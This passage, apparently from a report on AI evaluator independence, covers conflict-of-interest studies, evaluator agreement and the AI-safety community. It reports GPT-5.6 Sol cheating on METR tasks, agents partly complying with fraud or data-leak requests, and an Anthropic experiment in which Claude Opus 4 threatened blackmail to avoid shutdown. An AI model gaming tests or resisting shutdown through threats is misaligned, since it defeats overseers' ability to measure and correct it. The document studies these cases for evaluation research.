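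Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found two problems with disclosing conflicts of interest. In their experiments, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a better view, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. People who knew of this interest did not discount the advice enough, and disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt they had given fair warning, which made exaggeration seem more acceptable, and that they also inflated their advice because they expected people to discount it.

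Together, the two effects can leave people worse off than if they hadn't known about the conflict of interest. To use invented numbers, suppose a jar is worth $20. An adviser with an undisclosed interest says $24, and the listener believes it. With disclosure, the adviser says $26 and the listener subtracts $1, so the listener's error grows from $4 to $5. Disclosure helps only if the listener subtracts more than the extra exaggeration, and a listener who can't see the jar properly has no good way of knowing how much to subtract.

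Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined the two motives in further experiments and again found that disclosure could lead advisers to give more biased advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars in a market where advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

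Other laboratory experiments found that disclosure helps, or that feedback, sanctions and norms reduce its harmful effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge the disagreement but question how far the favourable results apply outside the laboratory. In their view, disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Patients rarely have such clear evidence about a doctor, and presumably neither do readers of an evaluator's report, particularly if the evaluator believes the biased findings.

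The evidence seems strong enough to reject disclosure as a cure for bias, but it doesn't justify keeping conflicts secret. A regulator or insurer that learns of a conflict can insist on a different evaluator, while the listener in the coin-jar experiment could only adjust an estimate. These experiments also tested the disclosure of interests, so they don't weaken the case for making developers publish every evaluation they commission.

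### How inspectors adapt to their workplace

The Gujarat experiment changed auditors' incentives. Other researchers have studied what happens when inspectors change workplaces. Car inspectors are useful for this because some work at several garages and every test is recorded. In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) analysed over three million vehicle emissions tests and found that inspectors who worked for more than one organisation adjusted their pass rates to those of their colleagues at each one. This can't be explained only by lenient garages hiring lenient people, because each inspector's pass rate would then stay roughly constant across garages.

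The effect was strongest at large facilities and corporate chains and weakest among inspectors who carried out many tests. Perhaps inspectors with more practice have firmer habits, or garages have less influence over them. The records don't include the reasons for the results, so they can't fully separate the influence of colleagues from that of managers who want satisfied customers. In either case, an inspector's certification is a weaker guide to the next test than one might hope.

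Customers affect inspections as well. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle tests from more than 11,000 facilities and found that inspectors were more lenient where facilities faced more competition. Drivers want their cars to pass, so they avoid garages that truthfully fail them. Deck and Tracy concluded that competition can protect clients, but their clients were guessing the value of a coin jar and wanted accurate advice, so they avoided advisers who had misled them. A developer commissioning an evaluation before a release could be in either position, depending on whether it mainly wants to find faults or to reassure others.

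In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. The audits were done by "social auditors," whom Western brands rely on to check their suppliers. They found that audit teams reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when the team had visited that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

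These are associations, since nobody assigned the teams at random. There were also no back-checks to establish how many violations each factory really had, and a factory might have fewer on a return visit because it had fixed the earlier ones. But the association with payment is in the direction one would expect from the Gujarat results. The findings on training and all-male teams also give some support to the idea that a varied and well-prepared group notices more. They don't establish that its members' errors are independent, which would require comparing several teams' reports on the same factory.

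### Can a professional identity make people dishonest?

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tried to isolate culture from pay and management. They asked about 200 bank employees each to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, and the employees knew which side would earn money. Beforehand, some answered questions that reminded them of their profession, while others answered unrelated questions.

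Researchers can't tell whether an individual cheated in such a task, but they can detect cheating from a group's total. For example, if 100 people each made 10 tosses and reported them honestly, they would report about 500 wins, with a standard deviation of about 16. A total of 550 would be very unlikely by chance. Bank employees were honest as a group if the researchers had not reminded them of their work, but those who had been thinking about banking cheated. Cohn and colleagues found no such effect among employees from other industries or among students, and concluded that the prevailing culture in banking weakened the norm of honesty.

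Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated this experiment with other banks. According to the news site Inverse, they tested 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of one in Asia, and reminding employees of their profession produced no significant dishonesty in either group. The researchers advise policymakers to be cautious about generalising from the original study. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, had already argued that the original data could be interpreted differently.

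The new samples included few of the banks approached. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that the researchers contacted 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and that only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Cohn's team replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less willing to let anyone test their staff. Both results could be correct, since banks' cultures may differ in whether they encourage cheating. That would fit the findings on car inspectors, whose behaviour depended on the particular garage and not just on the occupation. It also means that a study of the AI evaluators most willing to take part could make the rest look better than they are.

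### Precise and imprecise accounting standards

Accounting offers the best evidence on whether precise rules restrain people better than open-ended provisions. Two especially relevant studies, one of auditors and the other of executives who prepare the accounts, concern attempts to make a company's results look better, or occasionally worse, than they are.

*Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) draws on 515 occasions, recalled by 253 auditors at one large firm, when the auditors believed a client was trying to manipulate its reported profit. When the accounting standard was precise, managers tended to arrange the transaction itself to fit the wording. For example, an American rule used to treat a lease as a purchase if it ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life, so a company could write a lease for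 74% and keep the debt off its balance sheet. When the standard was imprecise, there was no such threshold to avoid, so managers tended to leave the transaction alone and use the freedom in how to account for it.

Nelson and colleagues found that auditors were less likely to demand a correction when clients had arranged transactions around a precise standard, or when unarranged transactions fell under an imprecise one. Precise standards therefore changed how clients manipulated their accounts but gave auditors no general advantage. Auditors were more likely to demand a correction when an attempt increased the current year's profit, when they considered the sum material (large enough to matter to a reader of the accounts), and when the client was small. The result for small clients fits the theory that auditors find it harder to refuse a client who brings in a lot of income, although a given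 sum is also more likely to be material in a small company's accounts.

This study relies on the memories of auditors at a single firm, who could not recall attempts they had never noticed. It can't show what the same auditor would have done with the same client under a different standard. That requires an experiment, and Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) ran two in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*. Their subjects were chief financial officers, who prepare accounts, so the results are not direct evidence about auditors' judgement. The officers reported less aggressively under the less precise standard and agreed with one another more, which is surprising if one expects vague wording to produce varied answers.

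A plausible explanation is that executives can defend an aggressive choice by showing that it complies with a precise rule, but under a vague one they have to worry about how an auditor, regulator or court will judge it later. The experiments also varied the strength of the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's financial reporting. A strong committee restrained the executives only when the standard was precise.

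An AI developer preparing its own risk report is in a similar position to a chief financial officer. The experiments therefore suggest that a requirement to take "appropriate measures" could make a developer more careful than a checklist would, provided the developer expects somebody competent to question its choices. American chief financial officers had good reason to expect such questioning. The case for precise rules is stronger where a developer does not expect it.

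Even a numerical limit leaves room for leniency in how people measure. Auditors in Gujarat responded to a precise limit on particulates by writing down numbers just below it. Car inspectors seem to do something similar. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a sharp break in the distribution of emissions results at the legal threshold. When the state tightened its standards, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A capability threshold stated as a number of hours would have the same weakness, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate.

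### What carries over to AI evaluation

A second team could check some of what AI evaluators report by rerunning a capability test on the same version of a model with the same tasks and harness, or by retrying an attack that the first team said the safeguards had blocked. In one respect this is easier than rechecking a textile plant, where emissions change from day to day, because a developer can keep a model exactly as it was. The developer would have to give the second team access, though. Back-checks also wouldn't stop a developer from showing evaluators a more tightly controlled system than the one its own staff use. Gujarat had a similar problem, because auditors there arranged their visits in advance and a plant could clean up for the day.

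The cost need not be prohibitive. Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of their reform at around $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, although they call these figures tentative. Back-checking a fifth of all test results would cost far more in AI, but AI developers have far more money than the plants in Gujarat, and the stakes are higher.

The other parts of the package are harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, dozens of audit firms and a standard set of measurements, so one certified firm could replace another. There are only a few frontier developers, and an evaluator may need months to understand one developer's systems. For financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they first have to learn a client's books. But Short and colleagues' finding about repeat visits is a reason to worry about long assignments. An outside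 body could manage this tension by assigning an evaluator for several years and occasionally sending in a team that has never worked with the developer. That body would also need some power over developers, because the plants in Gujarat cleaned up for a regulator that could cut off their electricity.

Back-checkers in Gujarat could measure the pollutant concentration that the law limited, but many of the most important judgements about AI can't be checked by measurement alone. When METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, repeating its tests could have confirmed the scores but not the inference from the scores to the conclusion. Repeating tests also can't confirm a judgement that a model's good behaviour in them will continue after release. Paying evaluators according to how well they match a second opinion on such questions would reward agreement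 rather than accuracy, and might teach them to guess what the other team will say.

The psychological findings probably apply most strongly to these same judgements. Moore and colleagues chose cases that the rules didn't settle, and found that professionals leaned towards an imaginary client despite clear ethical standards against it. AI evaluators have real clients, and often less definite criteria. Until someone finds a way to check their conclusions against outcomes, the closest substitute for a back-check is to give the same evidence to another evaluator with no ties to the developer and see whether the conclusion changes.

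## Do assessors given the same material agree?

A second opinion on a developer's evidence is hard to interpret unless we know how often competent evaluators disagree. If they often do, a different conclusion from an evaluator with no ties to the developer may reflect ordinary variation rather than bias in the first evaluation. The people who grade AI companies and test their models have published very little about how often they disagree.

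### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers judge whether a developer has met each of 100 requirements. Both say "met" on 70 and both say "not met" on 10. On another 10 only the first reviewer says "met", and on the last 10 only the second does. They agree on 80 of the 100, so their raw agreement is 0.80.

Each reviewer says "met" 80% of the time, though, so they would often agree even if they hadn't read the evidence. If they handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say "met" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the items and both would say "not met" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far the reviewers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

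κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the reviewers had both said "met" on 40 of 100 items and both said "not met" on another 40, raw agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60.

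Kappa is lower in the first example because the reviewers often disagree about failures. At least one of them marked 30 items "not met", and they agreed on only 10 of those. This rate of agreement on failures is probably the most important number for a safety review, and raw agreement doesn't show it.

### Grading the companies' safety frameworks

Several groups have graded frontier safety frameworks. They work largely from published documents, so it should be easy to find out whether they agree.

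Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies for the nonprofit SaferAI. They used 65 criteria, adapted from a risk-management method that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with others. This produced 780 scores, each on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. One researcher first scored three of the four areas of risk management, and a second scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". No two people scored the same item independently, and the paper's description of its method includes no figure for how often the reviewers disagreed with the first score.

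The team published over 100,000 words of reasoning, with the passages behind each score, so anyone can challenge a particular judgement. But readers still can't tell how much the scores would change with different graders. This matters because some of the gaps are tiny. Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. The 65 criteria aren't weighted equally, but if they were, raising three of DeepMind's scores from 25% to 50% would add just over a percentage point to its total and put it ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between those two scores isn't always sharp.

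In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Panellists grade only the areas that match their expertise and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every panellist gave a C or that the panel split evenly between A and F.

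Five companies appear in both gradings:

| Company | Overall framework score, 2025 | Panel's grade for frameworks, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The companies rank in the same order in both columns, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. The panel did its own grading, but it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence. By the formula for correlated judgements, two such gradings confirm less than two independent ones would. Companies also revised their frameworks between the two gradings, so a difference between the columns may reflect those revisions rather than disagreement.

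The two gradings give different impressions of how good the best framework is. A B− sounds fairly good, while Anthropic's 34% sounds low, though it is measured against a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. People can agree on which company is ahead and still disagree on whether any company has done enough, which is usually what a safety standard is used to judge.

Grades can also differ because graders assess different things. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues say their own grades differ from these because they counted only explicit commitments in the frameworks, whereas other assessments also consider things like safety research.

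Established methods can measure how much assessors disagree before their judgements are averaged. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests applying its rubric through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The first round shows how far the experts differed, and later rounds show how much disagreement remained after they had seen the group's views.

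Publishing an agreement figure is feasible. In *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers separately sorted 730 recommendations from papers about AI evaluation into categories, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.865 to 0.895. But sorting recommendations is surely easier than judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate, so framework graders shouldn't expect to match those figures.

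### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network of government institutes has published three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, multilingual and cybersecurity tests in February 2025, and tests of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the multilingual tests, for example, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and wrote the guide other institutes followed to label the answers. Some institutes ran their own tests in the later exercises, but the institutes mostly divided the work rather than independently repeating the same tests.

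The third exercise has the most detailed published figures on disagreement. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine participants tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. People and two other AI models acting as judges then labelled each run as a pass or a fail. One AI judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. These rates are not corrected for chance.

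The AI judges were usually more lenient than people. In some tasks, an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. People failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished. The judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that no Indian institute took part, and that the institutes best placed to notice such failures had the least control over the scoring tools.

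All these figures treat the human label as correct. Each institute labelled one to three languages, so many runs probably had only one institute's verdict, although Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's English labels. The organisers kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main labelling sheet to avoid influencing the human labellers, but the institutes discussed definitions with one another throughout. Seah and colleagues report that people sometimes judged the same run differently, though their main findings don't include a rate of human agreement.

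Some of the disputes were about what counts as safe, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. People also handled doubtful runs differently. Some insisted on a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked a run as impossible to assess, which excluded it from the rate of disagreement with the AI judges. People who avoided hard cases this way could therefore appear to agree with the judges more often.

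The models' inconsistency adds to the variation. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, two models attempted each of 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the tasks, and the other did so for 57%. Two institutes that each ran the tasks once could easily report different results without disagreeing about anything. The fraud and leakage results came from a single run for each model and language.

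Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, came closer to a real repetition. The Singapore and Korean institutes built separate test environments for the same 12 tasks to see whether the difference in environment affected the findings. The institutes designed the tasks and reviewed the results together, so they weren't fully independent, but a fault in one institute's software would not automatically appear in the other's. None of the three agents they tested completed every task both correctly and safely.

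The two institutes also tried to make the scoring less ambiguous. For example, assessors might check whether an agent had emailed any API keys, which are codes that give software access to a service, rather than whether it had emailed "sensitive information". Assessors will agree more often on the narrower criterion. But an agent that emailed someone's bank details would pass it, so the narrower wording improves accuracy only if other criteria cover other kinds of leak.

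The network has since tried to standardise evaluators' methods. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AISI, reports that the network has completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, which covers how to make results comparable through model settings and scoring criteria. Reuel and colleagues collected public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairings had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but published results often omit the settings needed to check this.

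### When the scoring convention decides the answer

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that evaluators could agree about every run and still report very different results. If three teams received METR's data and labeled every run identically, including which ones involved cheating, their kappa would be 1. But if each team used a different one of METR's three methods for treating the cheating runs, they would report time horizons of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours.

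The confidence intervals don't account for this kind of disagreement. The interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40 hours, so it excludes even the middle estimate. It reflects the uncertainty in the result if cheating counts as failure, but not the uncertainty about whether it should.

The choice of convention also affects how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A figure above 270 hours would presumably put it ahead of both. Because the result depends so heavily on the convention, METR was right to publish all three estimates, none of which it considered robust.

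It is also optimistic to assume that evaluators would label every run identically. METR's definition of cheating includes using strategies that a task disallows, and evaluators could disagree about what a loosely worded task disallows. A second reader could measure those disagreements with kappa because they concern individual runs. How to count cheating is a single decision that affects the whole result, so no agreement statistic on individual runs would detect the disagreement over it.

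### Two committees, the same papers

Machine-learning researchers have measured much more carefully how far they agree when reviewing one another's papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a random sample of papers to two committees. Cortes and Lawrence describe the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). In 2014 they chose 170 of 1,678 submissions, and each committee decided independently.

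Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version of the experiment from 2021. The committees, which didn't know they were part of an experiment, reached opposite decisions on 203 of the 882 papers analysed (23.0%). Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%, so kappa is about 0.345, slightly below that of the two imaginary reviewers above. This may overstate agreement, because it counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Without them, kappa falls to about 0.31.

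One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less on which papers deserved special presentation. One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Evaluators looking for the few most dangerous models or the few worst safety failures may face a similar problem, since it is hard to agree on rare cases.

Flagging papers for ethics review is a closer parallel to a safety evaluation, because reviewers had to notice a problem and decide whether it was serious enough to raise. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common. The committees still agreed on about 96% of all papers because both left nearly all of them unflagged, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.11.

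Discussion barely increased agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Someone who saw only one of these committees might have taken its unanimity as strong evidence that it was right.

Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the other committee's reviews to some of the senior reviewers who had handled disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the reviewers said the paper was borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. But some disagreements were useful, because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

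AI evaluators might agree more than these committees did. NeurIPS reviewers are unpaid and have to judge whether a paper is important enough to accept, which is partly a matter of taste. An AI evaluator may spend weeks on one model and has a written threshold to apply. But thresholds can be vague, and evaluators often have to choose the tests as well as judge the results.

### Agreement without accuracy

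Financial auditors can agree fairly closely on a well-defined task. In *An Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgements*, Ashton (1974) asked 63 auditors to rate the strength of a payroll system's controls in 32 invented cases. The correlation between two auditors' ratings averaged about 0.70. This is higher than the figure for the NeurIPS committees, even though averaging several reviewers' scores should have made the committees' results more stable. But the auditors belonged to the same profession and received the same short list of facts about each case. Because the cases were invented, nobody could check whether the auditors' common way of judging controls identified the payrolls that would have suffered errors or fraud.

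Disagreement between assessors is more informative about their accuracy than agreement is. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two assessors disagree, one of them must be wrong. Two assessors who disagree on 36% of cases must therefore have an average error rate of at least 18%. Agreement doesn't show that assessors are right, because two who always agree could both be wrong every time.

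Training can increase agreement without making anyone more accurate. Suppose 25 of a developer's 100 safeguards are faulty, and two reviewers trained on the same checklist find the same 15 faults and raise no false alarms. They agree on all 100 safeguards, so their kappa is 1, but they both miss the other 10 faults.

Two reviewers with different methods might also each find 15 faults and raise no false alarms. If their mistakes are independent, on average both will find nine of the faults, each will find six that the other misses, and both will miss four. Their raw agreement is then 0.88 and their kappa is about 0.53. Each is as accurate as the reviewers with the checklist, but together they find 21 of the 25 faults instead of 15. A developer or regulator who chose the pair with the higher kappa would leave six more faults undiscovered.

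## What surveys, interviews and funding records show about the evaluators' community

Reviewers who learned from the same checklist tend to miss the same faults. Whether AI evaluators also miss the same faults depends on where they trained, who pays them and which dangers they worry about. Researchers have asked people who audit hiring software and similar systems about these things directly. There is less evidence about the newer organisations that test frontier models, and much of it comes from staff biographies and donation records.

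### Algorithm auditors in 2022

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, made the first comprehensive attempt to find out who was auditing AI. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to every organisation on the list. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit. Most respondents described themselves as researchers, and 90 were in the United States.

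Respondents largely agreed that the law should require audits (95%) and some disclosure of the results (82%). They disagreed about the details:

- 53% would require audits only of high-stakes systems, and 42% would require them of all AI systems.
- 42% wanted auditors to release their full code, methods and outcomes, and 39% only the key metrics.
- 47% wanted the law to define what an audit involves, and 53% preferred it to provide standards and guidelines.

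Practitioners split almost evenly on the old question of whether the law should use precise rules or open-ended provisions. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, worried that if the law demanded "audits" without defining them, disingenuous businesses would rush in to sell them. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA worried that a legal definition would be too narrow.

The auditors shared few methods. Only 7% said they used a standardised framework and set of tools, and most built their own. This should make their errors less alike, but it also makes their results hard to compare.

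Auditors' practices often differed from what they supported. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation and four supplied results. Some may not have bothered to look for a link, but several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. O'Neil said that clients would not hire her if she demanded disclosure. An evaluator who is alone in demanding disclosure loses the contract, as in the problem of the two competing evaluators.

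Auditors also had little power over what companies did after an audit. Of the 43, 65% said companies would not commit to a deadline for fixing the problems an audit found. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the company never made.

Publishing seemed to help an auditor's reputation. When the survey asked respondents to name the best auditors, everyone named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues take this as a sign that disclosure builds trust. It may also reflect that people can only name auditors they have heard of. Two of the most frequently named auditors, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, were running the survey.

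One case suggests that the community would object to a breach of its norms. The hiring-software company pymetrics promoted a peer-reviewed study of its product as a "third-party audit", although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many members of the conference that had accepted the study criticised this in an open letter. It is unclear whether the criticism cost pymetrics or its auditors any business.

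For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. They had approached 100. All 34 worked in the private sector, and 18 of the organisations audited other companies.

Their audits went through the same planning, performing and reporting stages as a financial audit. But the auditor and the client negotiated the scope, and outside auditors often hoped the job would lead to more auditing and consulting work. Several also built models for the client to improve accuracy or reduce bias. An auditor who does this is partly checking their own work, which is a conflict of interest even if nobody pressures them.

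Most of the auditors focused on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand why a system produced a result). Schiff and colleagues attribute this to regulators' emphasis on technical risks. Auditors mostly consulted the client's technical and risk staff, and rarely the people whom the system might harm. So even auditors who built their own tools could overlook the same problems, because they were all preparing clients for the same regulations and consulting the same kinds of staff.

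The interviewers also asked auditors how they knew whether an audit had succeeded. Many had no specific measure, and some had not really thought about the question. On reflection, they mentioned completing the report or seeing the client adopt their recommendations. Neither measure checks the method against outcomes, since a client can adopt every recommendation in an audit that missed the main problem. Such a check would have been difficult anyway. One auditor said several systems she had audited were no longer in use, and that metrics from a year earlier were already out of date.

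### What has changed since then

Both studies gathered their evidence before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They describe people who mostly examined software built for particular purposes, such as choosing job applicants, so they are a poor guide to what METR or Apollo Research does now.

Opinion about regulating auditors may have shifted too. In the 2022 survey, formal accreditation of auditors was among the least popular of 13 possible reforms. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 California had passed a law creating a registry of evaluators, and more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluation. But the signatories weren't a sample of the profession, and people can support standards without wanting auditors to be licensed.

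The meaning of "third-party" has changed as well. For Costanza-Chock and colleagues, a third-party auditor had no contract with the company under review. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so its evaluation would not have counted as third-party by their definition. Evaluators have good reason to accept such agreements, because outsiders without one usually can't test a model before its release or see how a company uses it internally. But auditors who met the older definition had no obligation to the company. One journalist in the 2022 interviews gave companies all the data and code behind an audit, expecting them to search hard for mistakes and so make the published findings stronger. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish can't use a hostile company's scrutiny in this way.

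### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers can allow for an evaluator's ties only if they know about them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. It looked at what each report disclosed and did not judge the quality of the evaluation.

| Information | Reports that included it, out of 20 |
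| --- | --- |
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access to the model, computing resources and time | 7 |
| Peer review or quality checks before publication | 4 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| How evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts | 3 |
| What would make the findings out of date | 0 |

The three reports that mentioned selection, conflicts or contracts all came from developers, and they tended to discuss the people hired to attempt the same tasks for comparison rather than the evaluators. None of the seven reports from outside evaluators, including three from METR, mentioned any of these.

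A zero means only that a report left the information out, so even an evaluator with no conflicts would get one if its report didn't say so. But these omissions make it difficult to study whether ties to developers affect findings, because nobody can sort the reports by how the developer chose the evaluator or what the contract allowed. METR's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed more, describing both the non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's review of the text.

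Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten people who design, write or study evaluations. Three indicated that people currently judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and by impressions of their work. Interviewees also thought other evaluators used evaluation reports more than policymakers did, since policymakers have less time and technical knowledge. Reputation should therefore discourage sloppy methods fairly well, because other evaluators can recognise them. It is less likely to discourage favours to a developer if the report doesn't reveal the terms on which the evaluator worked.

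It isn't always clear who the auditor is. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews writing on system integration audits, which examine how an AI system works with other software and with the people and institutions around it. For example, a hospital might use one model to summarise patients' records and another to predict their risks from the summaries. Each model could pass its own tests while the combination gave dangerous advice. From 4,259 documents, the researchers selected 58 on this kind of audit. Over half didn't explicitly specify an auditor role, and nearly two thirds divided the auditing among several parties, such as developers, medical experts and users.

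Sharing the work can bring in useful knowledge, but it may leave nobody responsible for the conclusion. Nearly three quarters of the audits were internal, often because only insiders had access to the data and the model. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where outside auditors must complete specified training and follow a recognised standard.

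The review shows that published work gave little guidance on who should be accountable for an AI audit, but it is better evidence about how people write about audits than about how they carry them out. About two thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and someone proposing a new procedure may not have decided who would run it. The searches took place in November 2024, and fewer than a third of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems, so the review provides little evidence about the frontier evaluators of 2026.

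### The people who test frontier models

According to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years as a researcher there, and founded METR alone. METR was at first part of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. Soon afterwards it had 20 employees, and Time described it as the only safety-testing organisation to have worked with leading AI companies.

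Many of these evaluators belong to a wider community with strong views about AI. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies this community's epistemic culture, meaning its shared way of deciding what it knows. The paper argues that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), in the distant future and in threats to human survival have formed a single community around AI safety. Its members meet and develop their ideas through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions.

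A person could therefore learn about AI risk on a forum, find a job through the community's careers advice and then do research for an audience that largely shares the same assumptions. Those assumptions may be right, but agreement within the community about which risks matter most is weaker evidence than it looks. These shared assumptions probably affect which tests evaluators choose more than how they score them. METR's researchers look for abilities that could lead to catastrophe, while the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed looked for discrimination and breaches of privacy, so neither group is likely to find much of what the other is looking for.

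The community criticises its own methods. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on tests for scheming. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute complained that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and led researchers to exaggerate their findings. It compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers excited by the idea of talking to apes misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language.

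In a well-known experiment that illustrates the dispute, researchers at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Most news coverage didn't emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that a deliberately shocking demonstration was a good way to educate people about the risks. That is a reasonable purpose, but the experiment didn't measure how often a model would behave like this in ordinary use.

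The criticism is relevant to independence because the alleged error was alarmism. An evaluator who wanted to please a developer would probably understate the danger. Shared beliefs can lead evaluators to overstate it, particularly when a frightening result attracts attention. Practice may have improved since then. Apollo Research's 2026 tests of GPT-5.5 included a comparison condition, which the institute had said many earlier tests lacked.

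### The argument that independence is only an appearance

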